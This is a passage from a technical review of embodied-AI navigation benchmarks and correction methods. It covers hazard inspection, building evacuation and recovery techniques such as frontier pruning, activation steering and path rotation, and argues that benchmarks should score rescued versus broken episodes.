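GPT-5.5 kept 92 per cent of its F1 when it could not walk and 75 per cent when its view was fixed. This is partly because it walked very little even with all actions available, so removing walking hardly changed what it did. In that setting, 58 per cent of its actions were turns in place. Walking made up 43 per cent of the trained model's actions.

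Turning is a sensible way to begin, since an agent can see much of a single room by looking around once. But the scores of GPT-5.5 and the other untrained models rose quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off well before the 20 actions ran out. The models reported the obvious hazards near the starting point and found few others. The 20-action limit doesn't explain this, because the person who scored 98 worked under the same rules.

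Without walking, Seed-2.0-Pro lost 34 per cent of its F1, about the same proportion as the trained model, which lost 36 per cent. Yao and colleagues say that the commercial models gain little from being free to explore, which is true of GPT-5.5 but not of Seed-2.0-Pro. Seed-2.0-Pro's loss also shows that an agent can find or identify some of the hazards only by moving, so GPT-5.5 could have gained from walking too.

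Path length and collision counts don't penalize under-exploration, in which an agent leaves parts of a room unchecked. In an inspection, any unchecked part may contain a hazard that someone will assume isn't there.

### "Explore, Map, Remember, Decide": checking a whole building

La Malfa and colleagues test agents on an evacuation task, in which the agent must check a whole building for people and then name the safest room to gather them in. The 16 buildings are homes, offices, clinics and schools with four to six rooms each. The agent sees a quarter of its surroundings at a time. It can turn 90 degrees, move to an object it can see, go through a visible doorway, or stop and name a room. It is told how many rooms there are, but not what they contain.

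The benchmark has 18 measures covering four stages: what the agent saw, recorded, remembered and decided. The agent chooses a room by weighing four criteria: hazards, whether the room is a corridor, how many doorways people must pass through, and floor area. The choice counts as good if no other room is at least as good on all four criteria and better on at least one. For scoring, hazards are objects on a fixed list, such as knives, toasters and coffee machines.

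Each model is tested under two memory conditions. In the notes condition, a program stores the agent's map as text and shows it at every step with the current image. In the full-history condition, the agent keeps all its earlier images and answers but has no stored map. The table shows some of the results, and the figures in brackets are the expected scores for choosing at random among the rooms the agent entered.

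| Model and memory | Rooms entered | Stopped early | Good choice among rooms entered | Good choice in whole building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, notes | 98% | 6% | 74% (42%) | 74% (42%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, notes | 74% | 74% | 64% (51%) | 60% (49%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, full history | 95% | 21% | 61% (42%) | 61% (42%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, notes | 70% | 74% | 55% (53%) | 53% (51%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, full history | 93% | 10% | 70% (44%) | 70% (44%) |
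| Qwen3-VL 8B, notes | 43% | 46% | 79% (75%) | 47% (47%) |

Qwen3-VL 8B scores highest in the table at choosing among the rooms it entered, but lowest when the comparison includes the whole building. It entered so few rooms that choosing among them at random would have scored 75 per cent.

An agent stops early if it chooses to end the search before visiting every room and before the warning that its steps are running out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did this in about three quarters of episodes with notes, after using less than two thirds of their steps on average. La Malfa and colleagues calculated that an agent that knew the building could enter every room and look in all four directions with 40 to 65 per cent of the step budget, so the budget was large enough. The agents also knew how many rooms there were. Both models explored much more with full history, but the benchmark doesn't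 show why.

To save money, the researchers turned off extended reasoning for these two models and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. The models might explore more with their usual settings. Even on the low setting, Argon entered nearly every room, so not all current models under-explore.

### Tracing a missed hazard through the stages

Yao and colleagues describe a kitchen with a microwave on the floor and a shirt on the stove. An agent using Qwen3-VL-4B looked down, walked a short way, turned and ended the inspection, saying it saw no hazards. One of its images showed part of the stove area. HomeSafeBench counts the shirt as missed, but the score doesn't distinguish an agent that never saw the shirt properly from one that saw it and didn't recognise the danger. Yao and colleagues attribute the models' low scores to poor recognition in one part of the paper and to poor exploration in another.

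The stages that La Malfa and colleagues use could separate these explanations:

| Stage | What the evaluator checks | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Did the shirt cover at least 200 pixels in any image? | The agent never saw the hazard clearly |
| Map | Did the agent ever list the shirt in the right room? | It saw the shirt but didn't record it |
| Remember | Was the shirt still in its final map? | It recorded the shirt and then forgot it |
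| Decide | Did it report the shirt as a hazard? | It knew about the shirt but ignored the danger |

For the second check, the evaluator must ask the agent for its map during the episode. When the agent has its full history, La Malfa and colleagues ask every ten steps, using a copy of the conversation that they then delete so that the agent can't use its answer as notes. The example of the power strip beside the plant would pass the first check but fail a later one. The cause is easy to identify there because the planner receives only the current image and a list of its past actions.

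A failure at the second stage can still have more than one cause. La Malfa and colleagues chose the 200-pixel limit after testing Qwen3-VL 32B, which recognised about 30 per cent of objects below that size, 50 per cent of those between 200 and 400 pixels, and 85 per cent of the largest. So an agent can have an object in clear view without recognising it. Giving the agent a clear picture of the stove, as *EmbodiSafety* does with its hazards, would show whether it recognises the danger when it doesn't have to search.

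Combining the average scores for each stage gives a rough picture of what happens to every 100 objects that an agent could have seen, with full history:

| Model | Not seen | Seen but not recorded | Recorded, then forgotten | In final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 19 | 7 | 2 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 24 | 23 | 8 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 | 35 | 9 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 | 23 | 3 | 25 |
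| Qwen3-VL 235B | 53 | 31 | 3 | 13 |

Most of the objects that Gemma and Qwen miss are ones they never looked at, while most of those that Claude Sonnet 5.5 misses are ones it saw but didn't record. Better exploration alone would therefore help Claude less. These figures cover all objects, including chairs and windows, and an agent might record a knife more reliably. A safety benchmark should report the same breakdown for hazards alone.

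Results for each stage also distinguish the effects of smoke and darkness. Dense smoke reduced the share of objects that agents saw by 25 percentage points for open-weight models and 39 points for the others. Strong darkness reduced that share by only 7 and 12 points, respectively, but reduced the share of seen objects that agents recorded correctly by 28 and 31 points.

To test whether agents ignore what they have recorded, La Malfa and colleagues swapped the names of the chosen room and another room, for example calling the bedroom a living room, and then repeated the final decision. The objects and doorways in the map stayed the same. The openly available models switched to the room that now had the original name in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 9 per cent when nothing changed. For the other models, the figures were 22 and 5 per cent. When models switched rooms after the swap, the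 name seems to have outweighed the room's recorded contents. Argon showed no such effect.

### How realistic are the tests?

All three benchmarks use simulated household objects as hazards, and they favour dangers that are easy to show. For HomeSafeBench, a program placed objects in risky positions to create 3,042 possible hazards. GPT-5.5 was told to accept only those clearly visible in at least two of ten views, and it kept 580. A person who checked 116 of these found no errors. This filter leaves out dangers that are hard to see, such as a gas leak or a hot pan that looks cold. GPT-5.5 also judged the reports and was one of the models tested, which could bias the results in its favour.

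The test set's 3,000 hazards come from just 209 placements in four rooms, so it is less varied than its size suggests. All 174 electrical hazards come from five placements. Every room has at least one hazard, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can correctly report that a room is safe.

In "Explore, Map, Remember, Decide", the hazards don't change during the episode, and in many of the offices, clinics and schools the only hazards are a coffee machine and perhaps a microwave. Part of the agent's mission is to check that nobody is left inside, but the list of objects includes no people, and the benchmark measures this part only by how much of the building the agent covers.

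The actions are simplified too. "Go to" in SPOC and the equivalent command in "Explore, Map, Remember, Decide" take the robot to an object without making the model steer. This helps isolate the model's decisions, but it means a good score doesn't show that a robot could reach the stove safely. None of the three benchmarks scores collisions.

The benchmarks also differ in whether they score danger during the episode or only the outcome. SPOC checks its rules at every step. HomeSafeBench scores only the final list of reports, and "Explore, Map, Remember, Decide" scores the final choice of room along with what the agent saw and recorded. Neither penalizes the agent for going near a hazard. Smoke makes the images harder to read, but the robot can stay in it without penalty.

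Checking only the final state can miss hazards that occur during a task. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of household plans that leaves out uncertainty about what the agent perceives, 67 per cent of unsafe tasks on average involved hazards only during the task, 19 per cent only afterwards, and 14 per cent both.

A benchmark could score exposure by counting the steps an agent spends within a set distance of each hazard, with separate counts for before and after the hazard comes into view. Suppose a robot spends six steps within a metre of the stove, and a counter hides the shirt for the first two. The robot could not have known about the danger during those two steps. It may need one or two more to confirm what it sees, and the rest are avoidable. "Explore, Map, Remember, Decide" already records the robot's position and what is visible at each step, so it could add this score without new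 trials.

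## What has been shown about correcting poor exploration?

A correction method is a component that detects or changes poor exploration in an existing agent, called the base agent. It might stop a robot from turning back halfway to a door, or rotate a path that runs too close to a cabinet. To measure what the correction contributes, researchers have to run the base agent with and without it, keeping the model, memory and step budget the same. The trigger for the correction also matters, because a robot working alone has nobody to tell it that it is lost. The correction may also spoil episodes that would have gone well. If it rescues ten failed searches and ruins ten successful ones, the success rate stays the same.

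### Ruling out frontiers before choosing one

3D-Mem, the question-answering agent that *Prune-Then-Plan* modifies, gives a VLM a picture of each frontier at every step and heads for the one the model picks. A slightly different view can change the pick, so the robot may turn round before it reaches either place. The correction keeps 3D-Mem's memory and its list of frontiers, but uses the VLM only to rule frontiers out. At each step, the agent does the following:

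1. It labels each frontier's picture with a letter and reads off the probability that the VLM would answer with that letter. It divides each probability by the highest one, so the model's favourite scores 1.
2. It compares each score with the scores of N frontiers that people have labelled bad, and calculates p = (1 + number of bad frontiers with a higher score) ÷ (1 + N). A low p means that bad frontiers rarely score this high.
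3. It sorts its K frontiers from the lowest p to the highest and works down the list, keeping the frontier in position j if p is at most α ÷ (K − j + 1). At the first frontier that fails, it discards that one and all the rest.
4. It moves towards the nearest frontier it has kept, then starts again with new images.

To collect the labels, the researchers ran 3D-Mem on OpenEQA questions outside the test set. Two people looked at the question, the frontier pictures and the map built so far, and marked a frontier as bad if it led somewhere clearly irrelevant or would reveal little. They labelled about 5,500 frontiers and marked roughly 3,600 of them as bad.

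The rule in step 3 comes from the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, a statistical method for testing several hypotheses at once, in which α limits the chance of making even one false rejection. The researchers don't claim that guarantee here. They treat α as a setting that keeps more frontiers when it is higher, and they chose 0.5 after trying several values on 252 EXPRESS-Bench questions.

Suppose a robot in a hallway is looking for the stove, and the collection contains 999 bad frontiers.

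| Frontier | VLM probability | Score | Bad frontiers scoring higher | p | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway with tiled floor | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 7 m |
| End of the hallway | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3 m |
| Bathroom door | 0.10 | 0.17 | 599 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 m |

The corrected robot keeps the first two frontiers and discards the bathroom, then heads for the nearer of the two, the end of the hallway. 3D-Mem would head for the tiled doorway, and an agent that always takes the nearest frontier would go into the bathroom. Suppose that one step later the VLM gives the end of the hallway 0.55 and the tiled doorway 0.35. 3D-Mem would turn round and head for the end of the hallway. The corrected robot would still keep both frontiers and continue towards the end of the hallway, which is now closer.

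Pruning almost always keeps the VLM's top-scoring frontier, so the agent has somewhere to go. This is because the labelled collection excludes each step's top-scoring frontier, which gives a score of 1 the lowest possible p. The method is better suited to correcting indecision than confident mistakes, because when the VLM is confident and wrong, pruning can remove every alternative and send the robot the same way 3D-Mem would have gone.

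### Results on short and long routes

Both agents used Qwen2.5-VL 32B, a small model by current standards, and had 50 steps. The researchers applied EXPRESS-Bench's grounding check to both benchmarks, so SPL here weights the path by the grounded answer score instead of plain success.

| | OpenEQA, 3D-Mem | OpenEQA, with pruning | EXPRESS-Bench, 3D-Mem | EXPRESS-Bench, with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
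| SPL | 24.7 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Grounded answer score | 29.2 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Area under the coverage curve | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Mean turning angle | 70.4° | 45.9° | 66.7° | 45.8° |

On OpenEQA, SPL rose by 18 per cent, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the test has only 184 questions. The paper's headline figure of 49 per cent compares the method with Fine-EQA, a different agent. On EXPRESS-Bench, which has 1,787 questions, SPL hardly changed even though the oscillation rate (how often the agent faces the same choice of frontiers again) fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

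The supplement to *Prune-Then-Plan* attributes this to route length. About 80 per cent of EXPRESS-Bench questions have their answer within 10 metres, while no OpenEQA questions do. When the answer is one or two frontiers away, an agent has little opportunity to go back and forth.

| Distance to the answer | Questions | Questions included | SPL, 3D-Mem | SPL, with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 755 | 354 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
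| 5–10 m | 681 | 283 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| 10–20 m | 342 | 96 | 46.5 | 52.6 |

These averages include only questions on which at least one of the agents scored above zero. Across all 342 long-distance questions, the 6.1-point gain shrinks to about 1.7, because both agents failed on most of them. Weighting the three differences by the number of questions gives an overall gain of about 0.08, close to the reported 0.1. The same calculation puts both agents' overall SPL near 21 instead of 25.6, so the breakdown doesn't match the main results exactly. Route length explains the difference between the benchmarks well, but the labels also came from OpenEQA questions, so the pruning may simply fit that benchmark better.

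The corrected agent had also seen about 50 per cent more of each building, on average, by step 50. Each agent's average includes only the episodes still running at that step, and the agents stop at different times, so the two averages do not cover the same questions.

### What the pruning adds

On EXPRESS-Bench, the two halves of the method scored higher together than separately. Letting the VLM choose the frontier gave a grounded answer score of 37.82, and always going to the nearest frontier gave 36.93. Combining them, by pruning frontiers first and then going to the nearest one left, gave 39.54. The combination did best on five of the seven question types. Its biggest advantage was on questions that require everyday knowledge, where it scored 44.83 and neither half alone exceeded 40.34. On questions about the state of an object, such as whether a stove is off, always going to the nearest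 frontier scored slightly higher than the combination, at 46.62 against 45.97.

This comparison gives only answer scores for the nearest-frontier rule, not SPL or oscillation. That rule might remove most of the hesitation without any VLM or labels, and the pruning may matter mainly for avoiding irrelevant rooms, such as the bathroom in the example.

To test how much the method depends on careful labelling, the researchers randomly inverted some labels and reran the agent on OpenEQA. With 5 per cent inverted, the grounded answer score stayed at 34.3. With 10 per cent, it fell to 32.3, still above 3D-Mem's 29.2. Random errors partly cancel out across thousands of labels, so the test provides weaker evidence about systematic errors, such as two annotators both underrating hallways.

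Pruning adds only 6.6 per cent to the time per step because the extra VLM call reads probabilities and generates no text. Pruning runs at every step, even when the base agent is doing well, which may be why SPL fell by 0.3 and 1.2 points on routes under 10 metres. The results don't show how many questions 3D-Mem answered correctly but the corrected agent got wrong.

### Steering a model from the inside

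Pruning frontiers works only for agents that keep a list of them. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (September 2026), Makowski, Gode and colleagues instead change a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They use AwareVLN, a model that follows route instructions. At each decision, it either writes out some reasoning first or outputs a move directly. In simulation, it reasoned in 12 per cent of decisions with its usual camera and in only 3 per cent with a lower fisheye camera like the one on the real robot.

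The researchers recorded AwareVLN's activations at one layer, both when it was about to reason and when it was about to move directly. They averaged each group and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations at the start of the model's output pushes it towards reasoning:

new activations = old activations + strength × difference

In 306 simulated decisions with the fisheye camera, a strength of 0.5 raised the share that included reasoning to 20 per cent, and a strength of 4 raised it to 100 per cent. Adding random numbers instead left that share at 3 per cent or less, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just on disturbing the model.

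In the real-world trials, the unmodified model drove first. An operator switched on the steering after seeing the robot persist in a wrong choice or get stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2 to 74.4 per cent, and the robot recovered from 59.3 per cent of the initial failures. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries from 27 failures.

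Makowski and colleagues describe no trials in which a failed robot carried on, or tried again, without steering, so the steered robot had a second chance that the unsteered one did not. If unsteered second attempts had succeeded as often as first attempts, they would have turned about ten of the 27 failures into successes and raised overall success to about 60 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, since the failures include the hardest cases, but nobody measured it. The comparison with random numbers took place only in simulation and counted how often the model reasoned, not whether it reached its goal, so it doesn't fill this gap.

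The model's weights and the instructions stayed the same throughout, so the steering needed no retraining. But an operator had to recognise the failure, which is the difficult part. The steering came on only after a run had gone wrong, so it could not spoil a successful one. The trials therefore don't show what would happen if an automatic trigger sometimes switched it on during a good run. The researchers leave triggering without an operator to future work.

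### Turning a path away from obstacles

*EA-Nav* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that automatically corrects paths that come too close to obstacles. The system receives the goal's position and the robot's dimensions, because a gap that suits a small robot may be too narrow for a large one. It predicts a short path of eight points and estimates the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle. If the smallest distance is under 0.5 metres, it considers rotating the whole path by up to 45 degrees either way, in steps of 5 degrees, and chooses the smallest turn that it predicts to be safe.

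Real recordings contain few dangerous paths, so the researchers made more by stretching or shrinking recorded paths until the paths came close to obstacles, then rotating them. They tested the correction on paths made the same way and compared it with turning by a random angle.

| Body radius | Risky paths detected | False alarms | Success, learned correction | Success, random correction | Average turn, learned | Average turn, random |
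|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 84.9% | 0.0% | 57.0% | 66.2% | 12.3° | 22.0° |
| 1.0 m | 79.7% | 0.8% | 55.5% | 49.9% | 15.4° | 25.3° |
| 1.5 m | 79.4% | 1.0% | 57.2% | 42.4% | 13.0° | 23.2° |
| 2.0 m | 70.6% | 2.5% | 58.6% | 41.1% | 13.4° | 24.6° |
| 2.5 m | 73.8% | 5.3% | 66.0% | 39.8% | 18.3° | 22.6° |

For the smallest body, random turns avoided the obstacle more often than the learned ones. A small body has many safe directions, so a large turn in almost any direction works. But a larger turn takes the robot further off course, by about 37 centimetres for every metre it travels at 22 degrees, compared with 21 centimetres at 12.3 degrees. The success rate in the table measures only whether the turned path is safe, not whether the robot is still heading towards the goal.

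A robot with a radius of 0.5 metres is a metre wide, which is large for a home. The learned correction has its clearest advantage for much bigger machines, and the table doesn't show that it beats random turning for a household robot. It can also correct only the risks it detects. For the smallest body, detecting 85 per cent of risky paths and correcting 57 per cent of those would make slightly under half of all risky paths safe. The distance estimates are off by about half a metre on average, which is as much as the threshold.

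In complete simulated runs, the correction helped in all three sets of scenes. Success rose from 62 to 70 per cent in the easiest set, from 45 to 62 in a more cluttered one and from 43 to 60 indoors. SPL rose by 8 to 18 points, so the corrections don't seem to have added much travel. But Zhang and colleagues train the path predictor and the correction together in the final stage, so the comparison isolates the correction's effect less well than adding it to a finished agent would. They report neither collision rates nor results with random corrections for these runs.

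The real-world tests of EA-Nav used two robots, with five trials for each body size. On the standard wheeled robot, EA-Nav reached the goal three times and collided once, while NavDP, a competing system, reached it four times without a collision. EA-Nav did better than NavDP in the other five settings, but one trial changes a rate by 20 percentage points, and none of the real-world trials had the correction switched off. The only evidence on whether EA-Nav disturbs good behaviour is its false-alarm rate. This rate of unnecessary corrections is low, but it doesn't show how many episodes those corrections spoiled.

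### Rewording instructions, with a limit on harm

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) measure harm directly in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, but for a robot arm rather than for navigation. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm by turning images and an instruction into movements. Small changes in the instruction's wording can decide whether the arm succeeds. The researchers leave the VLA unchanged and train a second, smaller model to reword its instructions during the task.

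To find wordings that work, the method starts from descriptions of what the robot does in recorded videos and generates 16 variations for each task. It tests them in 1,000 simulated runs per task, or 320 on the real robot. The second model learns from the best variation. Another component learns to predict, from the first image and the task, how much rewording will raise or lower the success rate.

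The system rewords the instructions only if the predicted improvement is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using conformal prediction, the technique behind the stopping rule in *Explore until Confident*. To limit harmful rewording, they calibrate the threshold on cases in which rewording lowered the success rate, allowing the system to reword in up to 10 per cent of such cases.

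| Share of cases in which the system reworded | Simulation, threshold of zero | Simulation, conformal threshold | Real arm, threshold of zero | Real arm, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording harmful | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Rewording not harmful | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The limit worked as intended and prevented few useful interventions. The 9.3 per cent is a share of the harmful cases, but the published rates imply that harmful interventions also fell as a share of all interventions, from about 30 per cent to just under 10. Success rates changed much less. In simulation, the arm succeeded in 70.93 per cent of runs when the system always reworded, 74.96 per cent with a threshold of zero and 75.96 per cent with the conformal threshold. Many of the harmful interventions that the limit prevented might have done only slight damage, since a case counts as harmful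 however small the loss.

Jeong and colleagues calibrated on the same kinds of changed scenes and wordings that they tested on, and they acknowledge that the limit is guaranteed only for conditions like these.

Applying the method to exploration would need another change, because the system uses the first image to decide whether to intervene. That is reasonable when the whole task is on a table in front of the camera. But a robot in an upstairs bedroom can't tell from its first image whether it will get lost on the way to the stove. It would have to repeat the decision as it went, and the guarantee would have to cover the repeated decisions. Continued observation did help the arm, which succeeded in 75.0 per cent of runs when the system kept updating the wording of the instruction, compared with 71.3 per cent when it reworded the instruction once at the start.

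### Better reasoning without better actions

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, so it may be possible to correct the reasoning when it goes wrong. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called TRUST. A separate model takes the same images and the reasoning so far, and predicts whether the finished reasoning will be correct. When the prediction falls below a threshold, TRUST raises the probability of next words that lead to correct reasoning. It does not change the policy, which is the model that controls the robot.

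TRUST greatly improved the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. As judged by Claude Opus 5, its claims about whether the arm was holding an object went from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent correct, and its claims about what to do next went from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. However, task success over 1,509 simulated episodes went from 78.86 to 78.26 per cent. With TRUST, 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures, so the average alone could wrongly suggest that the correction did nothing. Some of these outcomes might also have changed in a rerun without TRUST, which would be worth measuring.

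The arm's movements often had little to do with the reasoning. When DeepThinkVLA stated that it would grasp or release something, the arm's fingers moved as stated 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time and otherwise barely moved. With TRUST, these figures improved to 14.0 and 10.4 per cent. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the arm succeeded in 86 with its own reasoning, 89 when that was replaced with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be chance, and they are no evidence that correct reasoning helps this policy more than gibberish does.

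TRUST had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, although TRUST made 5.6 per cent of the originally correct reasoning incorrect. On 300 difficult clips, the share with a collision fell from 15.33 to 10.67 per cent. TRUST also made each decision take about 81 per cent longer, a serious drawback in a moving car.

Karnik and colleagues chose those 300 clips because the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Some of that may have been bad luck, in which case a second uncorrected run would also have gone better. Luck doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, because choosing the best of four complete pieces of reasoning, scored by the same predictor, left the collision rate on these clips at 15.33 per cent. Across all 888 clips, however, correction lowered the rate only from 16.22 to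 15.32 per cent, or from 144 clips with a collision to 136. The difficult clips had 14 fewer, so the other 588 must have had six more, 104 instead of 98. That increase could be chance, but it is a reason to report results separately for the cases that the base agent already handled well.

These results also affect how to interpret the AwareVLN trials, in which steering made the model reason more often. The reasoning may have caused the robot's recovery if AwareVLN's moves depend on it as Alpamayo's do. But if they depend on it as little as DeepThinkVLA's do, the robot may have recovered only because something interrupted its loop. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish during a recovery would help show which explanation is right.

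## Should benchmarks test correction methods as well as agents?

Most navigation benchmarks score whole agents. To test correction methods too, a benchmark would need a correction track, which is a set of runs and scores that shows what a method changes in an existing agent. Researchers who build recovery tests have made some of the arguments for adding one. The unattributed arguments, including all the objections, are this report's analysis, based on how researchers have designed and reported their tests.

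### Reasons to test corrections

Besides its agent, a robot in everyday use would probably have a monitor that watches for trouble and a fallback, such as stopping or calling its owner. This is an assumption about commercial robots, but researchers already build such systems. In *AVERT-VLN* (2026), a monitor checks whether a robot has strayed from its instructions, and a person then helps it recover. *Recova* (2026) describes a robot arm whose main policy hands over to a recovery program when it runs out of steps or, in some tests, stops making progress. A score for the main policy alone wouldn't measure how well either system performs.

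Testing a correction can also test the diagnosis behind it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) traces failures in instruction following to particular capabilities, but a developer still has to work out what would fix them. *Verify then Steer* (2026) diagnoses "progress hallucination", in which an agent acts on a later part of its instructions than it has reached, and proposes a repair. For example, a robot told to go downstairs, cross the hallway and stop at the stove might start looking for the stove while still upstairs. The repair shifts the model's attention back towards an earlier part of the instructions. If this works better than shifting attention to a random part, that supports the diagnosis. A plausible diagnosis can also fail such a test. When Karnik and colleagues corrected a robot arm's reasoning, its success rate hardly changed.

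The most practical reason to test correction methods is that published ones are hard to compare. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) argue in *NavTrust* that navigation benchmarks lack a common framework for comparing ways to make agents more robust. The gains reported by Makowski and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Prune-Then-Plan* come from different agents, tasks and episodes, so nobody can rank them.

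A correction method can help one base agent and harm another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, disturbs a task while the arm is working, for example by moving the object it needs. It compares three interventions with letting the arm carry on. Hold pauses the arm, Reset returns it to its pose before the disturbance, and Retry replays movements from an undisturbed run. The last three columns give the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with carrying on.

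| Policy | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed | Hold | Retry | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | −15.7 | −40.8 | −31.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | +18.9 | −24.1 | +0.7 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 61.6% | +28.1 | −16.8 | +0.9 |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | +24.3 | −20.9 | −0.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 72.2% | +26.0 | −23.0 | +2.5 |

Pausing helped four policies a great deal and made the fifth much worse, so a test on any one of them could have misled. The gains are also suspiciously large. With Hold, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.2 per cent of runs, slightly more than with no disturbance. Waiting doesn't teach a policy how to handle a moved object, so the pause probably kept some disturbances from taking full effect.

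### Is a corrected agent just another agent?

A benchmark can already run an agent that uses a correction method and rank it like any other. Someone choosing a robot needs to know which complete system works best, and may not care which component is responsible for its performance.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) argues that an ordinary success rate can confuse general skill with recovery. A retrained robot arm may succeed more often because it grasps better on the first attempt. The paper's benchmark, FRBench, therefore divides each run into normal, error and recovery phases, and scores recovery only after confirming that a deliberately introduced error has taken effect.

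A success rate also doesn't show how much harm a correction method does. Suppose a base agent succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes. Method A rescues 12 of the failures but causes 2 of the successes to fail, while Method B rescues 20 and causes 10 to fail. Both reach 70 successes, but B does five times as much harm. The table also shows how often each method intervened. A missed trigger is a failure in which the method did nothing, and a false trigger is an intervention in an episode that the base agent would have completed alone.

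| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the method | 70% | 70% |
| Failures rescued | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Successes broken | 2 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Missed triggers | 24 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| False triggers | 4 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

When B intervenes by mistake, it makes the episode fail a third of the time, compared with half the time for A. B still does more harm overall because it intervenes by mistake far more often, so its trigger should be more selective. A's trigger should be more sensitive, because A rescues three quarters of the failures in which it intervenes but misses most failures.

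The two methods also suit different agents. If a method rescues a share r of failures and breaks a share h of successes, it raises the success rate only when the base agent's own success rate is below

r ÷ (r + h)

This limit is 90 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes, A would raise the total to about 83 and B would lower it to about 77. If it succeeds in only 40, A would raise the total to about 57 and B to about 63. The calculation assumes that r and h stay the same across agents, which may not hold because a better agent's remaining failures are probably harder to rescue.

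The evidence for A is stronger too. If a method were equally likely to rescue an episode and to break one, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about 10 per cent of the time.

The objection still holds for a buyer who only wants the best complete system. Benchmarks could also meet part of the need without a new track by publishing the result of every episode. Anyone could then compare the same episodes with and without a correction and count how many it rescued or harmed, but not how often it triggered wrongly or failed to trigger.

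### Recovery tests that already exist

Researchers have built many of the pieces needed to test correction methods, mostly for robot arms. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) lets a policy run normally and then introduces one error, such as shifting the gripper sideways. Every method faces the same errors at the same moments. The errors are small enough that the object stays visible and within reach, so the task is still possible.

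Without that precaution, a test may not measure recovery at all. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, five policies succeeded in about 70 to 99 per cent of runs under certain single disturbances, but in only 9 to 13 per cent when the benchmark combined them. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a policy that always completed one and always failed the other seven would score 12.5 per cent. The combined-disturbance scores are close to that figure, so the combinations may have made most of the tasks impossible.

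Other tests use failures that policies produced themselves. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) contains 2,178 recovery scenarios based on the failures of six models. *CARE* (2026) introduces FSR-Bench, which has 36 scenarios and generates new failures modeled on those in real runs. Tests like these can measure how often a method rescues a failing run, but an episode that starts with a failure can't show whether the method would spoil a good run.

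Agents also recover without help. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) studies agents that control robots directly, across 12 benchmarks. On average, they recovered from 37.7 per cent of failed actions within ten further actions, and from 63.7 per cent by the end of the episode. A correction method should get credit only for recoveries the agent would not have made without it. Identifying a recovery takes some judgement, and a second reading of 24 failures matched the first on 21.

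In navigation, *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) sends agents off course at the start and gives examples in which one agent continues the wrong way while another turns back. *AVERT-VLN* separately tests the trigger for correction with its LostAware benchmark, which pairs failed attempts to follow an instruction with the reference route for the same instruction and tests whether a monitor can recognise which of the two shows a lost agent.

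*NavTrust* comes closer to a correction track, because it compares the same episodes with and without faults and then tests four remedies. Noise in the depth readings, for example, cut the success rates of two object-search agents from 50 per cent to 2 per cent and 0 per cent. Three remedies further train the agent or parts added to it, and the fourth rewrites unclear or malicious instructions before the agent starts. Jiang and colleagues tested the remedies for camera and depth faults on only one agent, ETPNav, partly because training code for other agents was scarce.

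The results depended heavily on the type of fault. Adapters, small trainable modules added to the agent, preserved 89 per cent of its fault-free success rate under depth faults but only 33 per cent under camera faults. Judging by the published numbers, these percentages are relative to the original agent's fault-free success rate of about 65 per cent. The comparison doesn't include fault-free rates for the modified agents, so it doesn't show whether any remedy reduced success in episodes without faults.

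### Fitting the test, hidden information and cost

If a benchmark publishes its errors, developers may build methods that handle those errors and little else. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 on disturbed versions of eight tasks and tested it on other tasks. Its success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent with a shifted camera. The types of disturbance appear to have been the same in training and testing, so some of the gain with obstacles may come from learning how this benchmark places them.

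*CARE* reduces this problem by training on errors spread evenly over a set range and testing on errors that follow the pattern of real failures. A benchmark could also keep some types of failure secret, but it would still need regular updates because future agents will probably fail in different ways.

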